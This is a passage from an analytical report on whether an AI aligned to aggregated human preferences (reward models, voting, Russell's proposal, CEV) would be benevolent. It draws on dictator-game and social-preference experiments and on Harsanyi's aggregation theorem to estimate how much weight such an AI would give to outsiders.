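# Would an AI that follows aggregated human preferences be benevolent? The evidence from social preference experiments

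## The proposed targets and three tests of benevolence

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably on people's goals and values. Part of it is about how to give a machine any particular goal and keep it to that goal. The rest is about which goal to choose, known as the alignment target. Many researchers look for a target in preference aggregation, meaning any rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list among the basic assumptions of current practice that an AI serving several people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as it can. They reject this assumption and would rather align each system with norms that the people concerned have agreed on, but they concede that applied work mostly relies on it.

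Whether an AI that did what people on the whole want would be kind depends a good deal on what people want for one another. Economists and psychologists have studied this for more than forty years by having people divide real money with strangers. Their experiments measure social preferences, which depend on what other people receive as well as on what one receives oneself.

Whether the AI is benevolent also depends on whose preferences are aggregated. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked at an Oxford event whether an AI should attend to its designer, its user, everybody, or some weighted mix, and how it should weigh future generations. Here, "the counted" are the people whose preferences are aggregated, and "outsiders" are everyone else the AI's actions affect. Outsiders can rely only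 on whatever concern the counted have for them.

### Four families of target

Reward models are already in everyday use. Developers show people pairs of answers from an AI system and ask which is better. They fit a second model that scores answers, giving higher scores to those people tended to choose, and then train the system to produce high-scoring answers. The method is based on a simple theory of choice, in which the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]). Here E[U(c)] is the utility the person can expect from c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Usually a single score stands for all the raters, so it doesn't show where they disagreed. Only the raters' preferences are counted, and the raters are a much smaller group than the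 people who will live with the system.

A developer could instead hold votes, either on single answers or on principles for the AI to follow. Social choice theory, the study of rules for group decisions, offers many voting rules, such as majority rule between two options, points for each place in a voter's ranking, and approval of as many options as a voter likes. Most of these rules use only the order in which each person ranks the options and ignore how much each person cares, so ten people who slightly prefer a policy can outvote nine for whom it would be a disaster.

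Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them, as he explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he counts failures to act, commands, requests and even social structures as behaviour. The machine could in principle hold a separate model of each person on Earth. For decisions that affect many people, Russell has offered the example of a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, in a reply that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*.

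Russell's talk slides, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), cite a result by the economist John Harsanyi about policies that cannot be made better for one person without making them worse for another. If everyone shares the same beliefs about the future, any such policy maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, but the result does not specify the weights. Where beliefs differ, later work by Critch, Russell and Desai ties each person's weight to how well that person's predictions turn out, so people who start with equal weights may not keep them. Russell also lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems.

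Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the most ambitious of the four. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed it for a very powerful system that its makers already know how to align. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what existing humans would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, to the extent that most of them would then agree. The AI should leave people alone on matters where they would still differ, such as pizza toppings. A few people with a strong preference can outweigh many with a weak one, so CEV need not work like a majority vote.

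CEV counts everyone alive, including small children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. It does not count animals, the dead or people not yet born. Arbital's main defence of leaving out animals is that, if people ought to care about them, they would come to do so after thinking for longer, and the AI would act on that concern. A second, political reason is that animals, unlike people, cannot withdraw their support from the project. Under both arguments, the AI's treatment of animals still depends on how much people care about them.

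### Barnett's argument from spending

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, thinks that successfully aligning AI would not make it benevolent. He argues that, to a first approximation, aligned AI multiplies people's wealth, most of which they spend on themselves, their families and their friends. They will therefore probably use aligned AI for the same purposes, leaving only the remainder for the large impartial projects that moral philosophers recommend.

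His main evidence is a breakdown of American household spending in 2019, in which voluntary gifts and charity make up 3.1%. Meyers, Paulin and Thiel put cash contributions, the nearest official category, at 3.6% of average household spending in 2021, 3.8% in 2022, 3.1% in 2023 and 2.9% in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) gives 2.7% for 2025, or $2,237 out of $81,905. Average income before tax rose from $87,432 to $110,847 between 2021 and 2025. Higher prices account for most of that rise, and four years is a short period, but the figures show no sign that people give away a larger share as their incomes grow.

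The percentage is a rough measure of altruism, and it errs in both directions. The Census Bureau's *Section 19B*, the survey questionnaire's section on contributions, covers child support, alimony, birthday money and the expenses of students living away from home, along with gifts to homeless people and churches. Much of this money goes to family, and some of it is legally required, so the share that reaches strangers must be smaller than the headline figure. But the category also leaves out volunteer work and the taxes that fund welfare and foreign aid, even though many people vote for those taxes knowing they will have to pay them.

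Barnett's other example is meat. Most people eat it, and many of them will admit in private that they dislike the suffering it causes. Giving it up would cost them something, and for most people that settles the matter, even though the animals would gain far more than the people would lose. Barnett thinks the pattern is general: where a selfish wish and an altruistic one really conflict, the selfish one usually wins. He can imagine the same thing happening with AIs. If systems that could suffer turned out to be more productive, or cheaper to train, their owners would face the meat-eater's choice again. (Some of his critics expect selfish wants to run out once everyone is rich enough, which Barnett doubts.)

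Barnett expects that few people would buy a kinder machine if a company built one, for the same reason that few people would hire a worker who worked for all of humanity. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. As Rohin Shah explains in a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, a household robot with utilitarian goals would leave for Somalia, where people need its help more, so nobody would pay for one.

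Barnett concedes that selfish spending is not bad in itself. If everyone is rich, the result is not obviously worse when they spend their money on themselves than when they spend it on each other. But this holds only if everyone has money to spend and everyone who matters is among the spenders. Farm animals don't spend money, and any AIs that can suffer may not either.

Barnett's forecast is also about AIs that each serve one person or firm, not a single AI that serves an aggregate. Shah's summary gives an example of what can go wrong with separate agents, in which Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her AI arranges for Ivan to be later still. Separate agents favour people who care little about others, because those people's agents have more plans to choose from. Shah thinks that people's habit of penalising one another for such behaviour might keep it in check once everybody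 has an AI. A single AI working for both Harriet and Ivan would have much less reason to delay Ivan, because it would also be trying to satisfy his wish to be on time. Aggregation can therefore protect the people it counts from each other's selfishness in a way that separate AIs cannot. It gives no such protection to those it leaves out, such as pigs, so Barnett's evidence against aggregate targets is strongest where outsiders are concerned.

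### What would count as benevolent

Because "kind" is too vague a standard for judging a target, this report uses three tests. A target is benevolent if an AI that pursued it would give equal regard to everyone whose preferences are counted, give substantial positive weight to the interests of those outside that group, and give no weight to harm for its own sake.

Equal regard means that a gain of a given size matters equally, whichever of the counted people receives it. This does not require equal shares, so an AI could pass while giving most of a medicine to the sickest patients because they gain most from it. It would fail if it valued an hour of a shareholder's time at ten times an hour of a cleaner's merely because of who they were.

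The AI must give outsiders substantial weight, meaning enough to change what it does when the people whose preferences it counts would have to give up something they would notice. Barnett's meat-eaters give animals some weight, but not substantial weight, since it seldom changes what they eat. The test does not require equal weight, because that would build one contested moral theory into the definition. Someone who thinks animals do not matter can still apply the test to future people, or to foreigners if the raters all come from one country.

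A scenario on Arbital shows why equal regard is not enough. Suppose that 90% of humanity, even after ideal reflection, would endorse a world in which they had rights but were free to create artificial people and hurt them. An AI that served this majority could treat every living human with perfect fairness and still do something monstrous. As a safeguard, Arbital suggests letting the extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to the project approve or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if given the power. That might work, but it means giving up the idea that simply adding together everybody's preferences gives a safe guide.

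The ban on harm for its own sake targets spite, a negative weight on others that people show when they pay to make someone worse off. An AI that passes this test can still fine polluters to deter them or build a road that spoils somebody's view, but it cannot treat one person's wish to see another suffer as a reason to cause that suffering. Better information will not necessarily remove such wishes. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), appeals to Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others.

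Even rare spite can do great damage under the wrong rule. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a scheme in which people's representatives bargain over the future and a random person becomes dictator if the talks fail. If 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, then failed talks are worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm, and the rest would be better off agreeing.

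A target may also be merely typical, meaning that an AI pursuing it would give others the same weight that people now give them on average. A person's weight on others is how much they value a unit of gain to someone else relative to a unit of their own. If the average weight on a stranger were 0.2 (an invented figure), the average person would give up $1 for a stranger to gain $6, which is worth $1.20 to the giver, but not for the stranger to gain $4, which is worth only $0.80. An AI with a typical target would make the same trade-offs. It would treat others no worse than people do now, which is less reassuring for animals such as pigs than for human strangers.

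### The games

Much of the evidence about these weights comes from three simple games. In the dictator game, one person divides money with another, who has no say. For example, an experimenter gives Ann $10 and lets her pass any part of it to Ben, whom she will never meet. Someone who cared only about their own money would pass nothing, so anything Ann passes is a sign of another motive, such as concern for Ben, a sense of fairness, or a wish to look decent in front of the experimenter.

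The ultimatum game gives Ben a veto. Ann proposes $8 for herself and $2 for him. If he accepts, they each receive those amounts, and if he rejects the offer, both get nothing. A rejection means Ben gives up $2 to deprive Ann of $8, which nobody who cared only about money would do. He may be acting from spite, or he may be angry at a low offer but pleasant to anyone who treats him fairly, and we can't tell which from the rejection alone. Ann's motive is also hard to infer from her offer, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection may well offer half.

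In the public goods game, the members of a group choose how much to pay into a shared fund. Suppose four people have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they pay in and splits the total equally among all four. Each leaves with $20 if everybody pays in everything, and with $10 if nobody pays. If three pay in full and the fourth keeps the $10, the fund grows from $30 to $60 and each person's share is $15, so the payers leave with $15 and the fourth with $25. Each dollar paid in returns 50 cents to the person who paid it and gives the other three $1.50 between them. A player with a weight on others above one third would find it worth paying, even if they expected nobody else to pay.

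Experimenters pay out these sums for real because it costs nothing to be generous in answer to a hypothetical question. When the money is real, Ann has to give up $2 to appear $2 generous. Economists call the preferences they infer from a person's choices revealed preferences, and Russell's machine would depend heavily on the same kind of inference. In both cases, the inference can go wrong by treating a mistake as a preference. Russell points out that a machine that assumed chess players were perfectly rational would infer from a blunder that the player wanted to lose. Similarly, a player who pays into the shared fund after misreading the instructions will look generous in the data.

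## What happens to selfishness when preferences are added up

Suppose an AI maximises the plain sum of the preferences of n people, the counted. Each of them puts a weight of 1 on a unit of gain to themselves, a on a unit of gain to any other counted person, and b on a unit of gain to any outsider. If Ann is one of the counted, a unit of gain to her adds 1 to the sum through her own preferences and a through each of the other n − 1 people's. An outsider's own preferences don't enter the sum, so a unit of gain to an outsider adds only b for each of the n people. The AI therefore gives these weights:

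- each counted person: 1 + (n − 1)a
- each outsider: nb

If everybody is completely selfish, a and b are both 0. Each counted person then gets a weight of 1, so the AI is impartial among them even though none of them is impartial. If Ann and Ben both want the last dose of a medicine, the AI gives it to whichever of them gains more. But outsiders get a weight of 0, so the AI would let any number of them die to save Ann a minute's wait.

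A little concern for others changes the result greatly. Let n be 1,000 and let a and b both be 0.05. A counted person gets a total weight of 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, and an outsider gets 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, which is 98% as much. These people are fairly selfish, yet the AI is close to impartial, because each person's extra concern for themselves is added only once, while people's slight concern for each other person is added about a thousand times. With a billion people, weights of one in a million would be enough to give outsiders 99.9% as much weight as counted people.

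The outsiders do so well here only because people care about them as much as about strangers in their own group. If b were 0.01 and a stayed at 0.05, an outsider would get 10 against 50.95, or about 20%. As n grows, the ratio approaches b/a. Adding preferences up removes people's favouritism towards themselves and leaves their favouritism towards their own group intact. For a large group, then, it matters less how selfish people are than how they value a stranger outside the group compared with a stranger inside it. (Large numbers multiply hostility in the same way, which is one reason to exclude spiteful preferences before adding. And the formula holds only for sums: majority rule and the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains together, treat concern for others differently.)

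### Concern per head or a fixed amount

The calculation assumes that someone who puts a weight of 0.05 on one stranger also puts 0.05 on each of a thousand strangers. Such a person would refuse to pay $1 to give one stranger $15, which they would value at only 75 cents, but would pay $1 to give a thousand strangers $1 each, which they would value at $50. Perhaps few people are like that, and most may instead have a limited amount of concern, which they spread more thinly as the number of people in need grows.

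Suppose each of the 1,000 counted people spreads a total weight of 0.3 over the other 999 and a total of 0.1 over 1,000 outsiders. A counted person gets 1 from themselves and 0.3 from everyone else together, or 1.3. An outsider gets 0.0001 from each of 1,000 people, or 0.1, which is about 8% of a counted person's weight. Enlarging both groups no longer helps the outsiders, and enlarging only their group reduces the weight each of them gets. With 10,000 outsiders, each gets less than 1% of a counted person's weight. The outsiders may include animals and everyone not yet born, so they could easily outnumber the counted people by far more than ten to one.

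A dictator game with one recipient can't distinguish the two cases, because a person with a fixed amount of concern could direct all of it to that recipient. Predicting the result of adding up preferences requires knowing how people's concern changes as the number of recipients grows.

### What people do when there are more recipients

In dictator games, people tend to give away more money in total when there are more recipients. This is evidence against the idea that people have a strictly fixed amount of concern to divide among recipients, so that they care less about each one's gain when there are more of them. But it is only weak evidence that total concern grows in proportion to the number of recipients, because a dictator who believed in equal shares would give away 50% with one recipient and 67% with two, even without caring more in total about two people than about one.

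Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, tested the question more directly. He gave 120 people 24 decisions each about how many tokens to keep and how many to pass, and paid them for one decision chosen at random. Each token passed paid the same sum to every recipient, and there were one, two, three, four, five or nine recipients. When people had 90 tokens, each worth 10 cents to the keeper or 10 cents to every recipient, they passed 22 on average with one recipient and 31 with three. That is about 40% more tokens, although each token passed gave the three recipients three times as much money in total.

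The number of tokens people pass is only a rough guide to their concern, because someone who can do the same good with fewer tokens may decide to pass fewer. Andreoni therefore used all 24 decisions to estimate how much people valued the gifts themselves. For the average person, the value of giving the same sum to each of n people grew as n to the power 0.68. A power of 1 would mean that people counted every recipient in full, and a power of 0 would mean that they ignored the number of recipients. Giving $1 to each of two people was worth about as much to the giver as giving $1.59 to one. A tenth recipient would add only 0.32 of what the first was worth. Extrapolating much further, Andreoni puts the 101st recipient at 0.15 of the first and the 1,001st at 0.07.

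Individuals varied widely around the average. Eleven people kept everything in every decision. Of the other 109, a quarter were best described as ignoring the number of recipients, 17% as counting every recipient in full, and the remaining 58% as somewhere in between. Whether recipients could also pass tokens back made no significant difference, so people were probably not giving in order to get gifts in return. Earlier experiments that Andreoni reviews also suggest that the number of people matters less as it grows. In one set of public goods games, when giving was expensive, groups of four gave less than groups of ten, but groups of 40 and 100 behaved much alike.

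The same sum can be done with concern for a group growing as its size to the power 0.68. There are still 1,000 counted people and 1,000 outsiders, and the weight on a single stranger is still 0.05. Since 1,000 to the power 0.68 is about 110, each counted person values one unit of gain for every outsider at 110 × 0.05 = 5.5. They value one unit for every counted person at 5.5 + 1 = 6.5, because they receive a unit themselves. An outsider's weight is then about 85% of a counted person's, much closer to the 98% of the first case than to the 8% of the second. If there are a hundred times as many outsiders as counted people, it drops to about 19%. These figures extrapolate very far from a result for groups of at most nine, and they assume that people feel the same about outsiders as about the other people in the laboratory.

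They also use the average person, whereas an actual sum would add up different people. With 1,000 recipients, someone who counts them all in full feels 1,000 times the concern they would feel for one, while someone who ignores the number feels only as much as they would for one. In a plain sum, much of the weight on outsiders would therefore come from the 17%.

Gifts can also make concern look greater than it is. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that if donors cared only about the total a cause received, the fraction of people who gave anything would shrink towards zero as the economy grew, because each person could leave the giving to somebody else. In reality, many people give to charity even in large economies. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) proposes that people benefit from the act of giving itself, which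 Andreoni calls warm-glow giving, and so value their own gift more than an equal gift from a neighbour or the government.

Warm glow, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, makes it hard to estimate a and b from donations. If an AI provides the help itself, nobody gets the warm glow because nobody has given anything. The weight on others should therefore include only concern for the recipient's gain, and donations may greatly overstate that concern. An AI that treated warm glow as a preference in its own right could satisfy it by giving people opportunities to donate, even if the donations did little good.

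### Harsanyi's argument for adding

So far I have assumed that the AI adds people's preferences together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers who defend this sum as a target for AI usually appeal to a theorem from Harsanyi's (1955) *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. The theorem has two requirements. The first is that each person's preferences, and the AI's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent must be able to rank any two prospects, rank them consistently, keep the same ranking when an equal chance of some third thing is added to both, and treat no outcome as infinitely better than another. The second, called the Pareto principle, is that the AI must rank one prospect at least as high as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and higher if it is also better for someone. If both requirements hold, the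 AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The example compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so by the Pareto principle the AI must rank them equally. If the outcome with two coconuts counts as zero, the first toss is worth half the value of pleasing both people, and the second is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Since the tosses are equally good, pleasing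 both must be worth exactly as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone.

Someone who cares about equality can object, because Ann and Bob always end up equally well off in the first toss and never do in the second. Some philosophers reject the Pareto principle for risky prospects but keep it for outcomes that are certain. Harsanyi's own proof of his theorem contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but there are now several correct proofs.

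The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal. It argues that even people who dislike adding utilities should accept doing so, because any other rule could lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. This is a good reason to add utilities if one accepts the axioms, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to be benevolent. The theorem takes the list of people as given, applies equally whether they are altruistic or selfish, and doesn't protect anyone who isn't on the list.

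The theorem also leaves open how much weight each person gets. Narens and Skyrms illustrate the difficulty with Adam and Eve, who are trying to decide whether Adam's loss from doing the washing is small compared with Eve's gain from being spared it. Each can know the other's preferences perfectly and still be stuck, because a utility scale has no natural unit. Multiplying all of Eve's numbers by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her gain look ten times as large next to Adam's loss. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem therefore cannot guarantee people equal weights unless the size of the numbers means something. The formulas at the start of this section avoided the problem by setting everyone's own unit of gain to 1. If the unit is a dollar, that treats a dollar as mattering equally to a banker and a cleaner.

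Harsanyi thought people could compare different people's utilities by empathy. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) he suggests asking whether one would rather be in Adam's position with Adam's tastes or in Eve's position with Eve's. He concedes that nobody can do this without bias, but he thinks a careful person can come reasonably close, much as a historian with strong political views can still write fairly about the past. An AI's developers would have to rely on such judgments or find a mechanical substitute.

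If everyone's utility can be put on one scale, adding it up makes selfish people's caution about risk work like concern for the badly off. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. They would then prefer 5 units of well-being for certain (utility 2.24) to a coin toss between 10 and nothing (average utility 1.58). Now suppose an AI can either give two people 5 units each or give one of them 10 and the other none. The utilities add up to 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second, so the AI shares equally, even if neither person cares about the other. Amartya Sen used this possibility to argue that Harsanyi had not proved utilitarianism, which adds up well-being itself and would be indifferent between the two. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise quantity independent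 of utility. Whoever is right, the extra help goes to the worst-off among the people whose preferences are counted, and outsiders gain nothing from it.

### Giving everyone the same total weight

A developer who distrusts empathy could scale each person's weights to total 1. Each person would then have the same amount of influence to divide between their own interests, those of other counted people and those of outsiders. This looks fair, and it stops a fanatic from dominating the sum by caring a million times as much as anybody else.

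Giving each person a total weight of 1 also determines how the AI will treat outsiders. With n people, the whole sum contains n units of weight. If person i gives outsiders a share sᵢ, outsiders receive s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ out of n, which is the average share. Whatever experiments find about human generosity, an AI with this target will therefore treat outsiders only as well as people do on average. For example, if people on average give 3% of their weight to outsiders, so will the AI.

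Scaling makes the most difference when a few people care a great deal about others. Suppose the preferences of 1,000 people are counted and those of 1,000 outsiders are not. Of the people counted, 990 care only about themselves, and the other ten put a weight of 1 on everybody. In a plain sum, each outsider gets 10 and each selfish person gets 11, so an outsider has 91% of a selfish person's weight. After scaling, each of the ten has to divide a total of 1 among 2,000 people. Each outsider then gets 0.005 and each selfish person 1.005, so an outsider has only about 0.5% of a selfish person's weight.

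The ten impartial people also end up with a weight of 0.005 each, so the AI would value an hour of a selfish person's time at about 200 hours of theirs. A target that works this way fails the test of equal regard. A defender of scaling could reply that the impartial people are getting what they asked for, since they wanted everyone's interests served equally, but they didn't ask to count for less than everyone else. People who understood the rule would also have a good reason to hide their kindness.

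### Does adding count popular people twice?

A plain sum of preferences can also give people unequal weight. The formula 1 + (n − 1)a applies to every counted person only if each of them puts the same weight, a, on everyone else. But some people are loved and others have nobody. If twenty relatives and friends each put a weight of 0.3 on Ann, she gets 1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7, while a man nobody else cares about gets 1.

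Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, considers this a plain mistake and gives an example with two people. The first cares only about his own welfare. The second cares about her own welfare and also about his, at half the weight she gives her own. Policy x would give him 2 units of welfare and her 7. Policy y would give him 6 and her 2.

| | His welfare | Her welfare | Sum of welfare | His utility | Her utility | Sum of utility |
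|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Policy y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher under x, but total utility, which includes her concern for him, is higher under y. This is because total utility counts his welfare one and a half times and hers once. She prefers x, by 8 to 5, so the AI would be using her kindness to overrule her. Scaling her weights to total 1 makes this worse. Her own welfare then gets a weight of two thirds and his gets one third, so once the two utilities are added, his welfare counts twice as much as hers.

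To avoid this problem, Harsanyi says in a note to the 1992 paper that the social sum should exclude all external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held a similar view. As The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy summarises it, my wish to be rich should count, and so should yours, but my wish that you be poor should not. According to the same entry, critics doubt that anyone can clearly separate the two kinds of preference.

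Ng thinks excluding all preferences about other people goes too far. He imagines drawing lots to decide which of two people must die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who would suffer badly from her death. Most people would hope that the second survives, and in his view they would be right, because the relatives' grief is part of the relatives' own welfare. He calls this effect on one's own welfare "minding", and counts it. He excludes "concerning", a wish for someone else's good that goes beyond any effect on one's own happiness. To show that concerning exists, he describes a choice between two buttons. One makes you very slightly happier and sends everybody else to hell, the other gives everybody else a good life, and you will forget the choice immediately. Most people would press the second, although they could expect no pleasure or relief from it.

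A defender of the full sum can answer that nothing counts twice. Ng's example has two people, each with one set of preferences, and the AI adds each set once. If a mother wants her son's happiness more than her own, ignoring that wish means ignoring what she cares about most. This reply is strong if the aim is to satisfy preferences, but much weaker if the aim is to treat people equally, because the friendless man has done nothing to deserve only a seventh of Ann's weight. Ng makes the point with neglected children, arguing that the law should ensure their welfare counts as much as their parents', and no more. However, his distinction would be hard to apply for an AI that learned from behaviour, since a mother's sacrifice may come from minding, concerning or both.

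Excluding all external preferences sets a and b to 0. This remedy restores perfect impartiality among the people counted, but it also removes the only weight outsiders had, a drawback that does not appear in the examples with two people. In a note, Harsanyi includes desires about the distant future and remote parts of the universe among those to leave out, and adds that sensible people would give them very low priority anyway.

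The double-counting argument doesn't support this part of the exclusion, because the sum doesn't include outsiders' welfare at all. Ng rejects counting pure concern for others where the sum already takes full account of their welfare, which leaves room for counting concern about those it omits. A developer could therefore drop a and keep b. But with 1,000 counted people and a b of 0.05, each outsider would get a weight of 50 against a counted person's 1, which is no more sensible than 0. If each counted person instead spread the fixed amount of 0.1 over 1,000 outsiders, each outsider would get a total weight of 0.1. To give outsiders a weight that doesn't vary in this way with the size of the group, the developer would have to put their welfare into the sum directly. The AI would then be kind to outsiders because its developer had chosen this, whatever the counted people wanted.

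## Measuring how much people value a stranger's gain

The sums in the last section used invented weights, such as 0.05 for a stranger. Most real estimates come from dictator games. Christoph Engel combined the results of these games in a 2011 meta-analysis, which Lehtinen describes in *An Outline of the Dictator Game* (2024). Engel collected 129 papers from 1992 to 2009 and left out 76 experiments that were different games, for instance because the recipient had some power over the outcome. The papers contained 616 treatments, each a version of the game played by one group. Dictators gave away 28.35% of the money on average, and the average was zero in only six treatments. Engel also calculated the average for the 445 treatments with a known margin of error, counting the more precise results more heavily, and it was about the same.

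Most dictators gave amounts far from the 28% average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything, which means the other 42% must have averaged about 35%. The average would be 28% if everybody gave that amount, but also if 28% of people gave everything and the rest gave nothing. A majority vote on whether to help a stranger would probably pass in the first population and fail in the second.

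### From gifts to weights

The share of money people give away differs from the weight they put on others' gains, meaning how much they value a stranger's dollar relative to their own. Suppose Ann has $10 and always values a dollar for Ben as much as 30 cents for herself. She would keep all $10, because she values each dollar more when she has it than when Ben does. If she valued Ben's dollar at $1.10, she would give him all $10. No fixed weight would lead her to give $3. To explain why people give away only part of their money, economists have to let the weight change as Ann gives, and most of their models make it depend on whether she has more or less than Ben.

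Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, write a person's utility as

u = (1 − αs − βr) · own + (αs + βr) · other

Here s is 1 if the person has less than the other player and 0 if not, while r is 1 if the person has more and 0 if not. So α is the share of their concern that goes to the other player when they are behind, and β is the share when they are ahead. (This β is unrelated to the β in reward models.) The other player's share and the person's own share always add up to 1, as in the scaled sums of the last section. Dividing the other player's share by the person's own gives the weight on others, which is α/(1 − α) when the person is behind and β/(1 − β) when they are ahead.

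In one of their choices, a player could take 1,050 points and leave the other player 270, or take 690 and leave 390. A hundred points were worth one Swiss franc. The chooser is ahead either way, so only β matters. The second option costs her 360 points and gives the other player 120, so she prefers it if 120β exceeds 360(1 − β), which requires a β above 0.75, or equivalently a weight above 3 on the other player's gain. Someone with a β of 0.25 would get a utility of 855 from the first option and 615 from the second, so she would choose the first. Her weight on the other player's gain is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, so she would help only if giving the other player a franc cost her less than a third of a franc.

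Bruhin and colleagues offered students in Zurich 39 choices like this at different prices, and repeated them three months later. In each session, they paid students according to three randomly drawn decisions. To estimate the students' preferences, they assumed that people usually pick the option with the higher utility but sometimes make mistakes. They modeled this with the same exponential formula that developers use to fit reward models. Of the 174 students who came to both sessions, they dropped 14 whose choices were too erratic to fit.

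If the remaining 160 people are treated as one typical person, that person puts a weight of about 0.25 on a poorer stranger's payoff (β) and just under 0.1 on a richer stranger's (α). This person would pay 33 cents to give a poorer stranger $1, but only about 10 cents to give a richer one $1. In other rounds, the other player first made a kind or unkind move. After a kind move, the typical person would pay at most 50 cents instead of 33, so most of the concern did not depend on anything the stranger had done.

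### Dislike of inequality and concern for the total

The main theories differ on the signs of α and β. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality in both directions, which makes β positive and α negative. Fehr and Charness (2023) explain in *Social Preferences* that the same preferences can then account for both generosity in the dictator game and rejections in the ultimatum game. If Ben accepts the earlier offer of $2 for him and $8 for Ann, his utility is 2(1 − α) + 8α, or 2 + 6α. Rejecting gives him 0, so he rejects if α is below −1/3. At that point his weight on Ann's money is −0.25 relative to his own, so her $8 cancels out his $2.

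Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin argued in 2002 that people care about the total and about whoever has least. In that case, α and β are both positive, and β is larger. In one of their tasks, 69% of students chose 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. When the generous option left the chooser with 375, half still took it. Both generous options left the chooser with less than the other person, so someone who disliked being behind would have refused them. However, in the second case the chooser gave up only $1 for every $14 the other person gained, so a weight of about 0.07 on the other person's gain was enough to make the generous option worth choosing. Students of economics and business may also be unusual. Fehr and Charness cite later work in which most of them preferred a larger total to an equal division, while most people in other groups, including students of other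 subjects and junior bank employees, preferred equality.

If α is negative rather than positive, an AI that adds up preferences will count a rich person's loss as a small benefit to everyone poorer, even if nobody receives the money.

Neither theory in its simplest form explains why so many people give something but less than half. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, point out that in Fehr and Schmidt's formula a dictator with a β below 0.5 should keep everything and one with a β above 0.5 should give exactly half. Only someone whose β was exactly 0.5 would be willing to give, say, 30%. The weight probably falls gradually as the gap between the two people closes, in which case a single figure for β is an average over gaps of different sizes.

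James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people's choices fit any stable preferences. They gave each person between eight and eleven dictator games with different sums of money and different prices of giving. If a consistent person picks division A when division B is available, they should not pick B in another game where A would have cost less. According to Engelmann and Strobel, about 98% of people made choices that a single utility function could explain. Of these people, 47.2% were close to selfish, 30.4% tended to equalise the payoffs, and 22.4% tended to give the money to whichever player would get more out of it. People therefore respond sensibly to prices within one kind of game, though they might behave differently in another kind.

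### How many people care, and how much

Bruhin and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar weights, without deciding in advance which types to look for. Three groups gave the clearest and most stable result.

| Type | Share of students | Weight on a poorer stranger | Weight on a richer stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
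| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | about 0 | negative |

People of the third type would probably pay about 30 cents to make a richer stranger $1 poorer, which means they give the stranger's gain a weight of about −0.3 relative to their own. Bruhin and colleagues say 78 cents, but they seem to have lost a minus sign. In their formula, an α of about −0.44 gives 30 cents, or 78 cents if the minus sign is dropped. With the sign kept, 78 cents would require an α of about −3.5, and their games could only detect values down to −3.

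The average weight on a poorer stranger across the three types is about 0.42, and strong altruists account for more than four fifths of it. The median student is a moderate altruist with a weight of 0.15. Summing these students' preferences would therefore give a poorer stranger far more weight than following the median student would. With the third type's weight at −0.3, the average weight on a richer stranger is only about 0.08.

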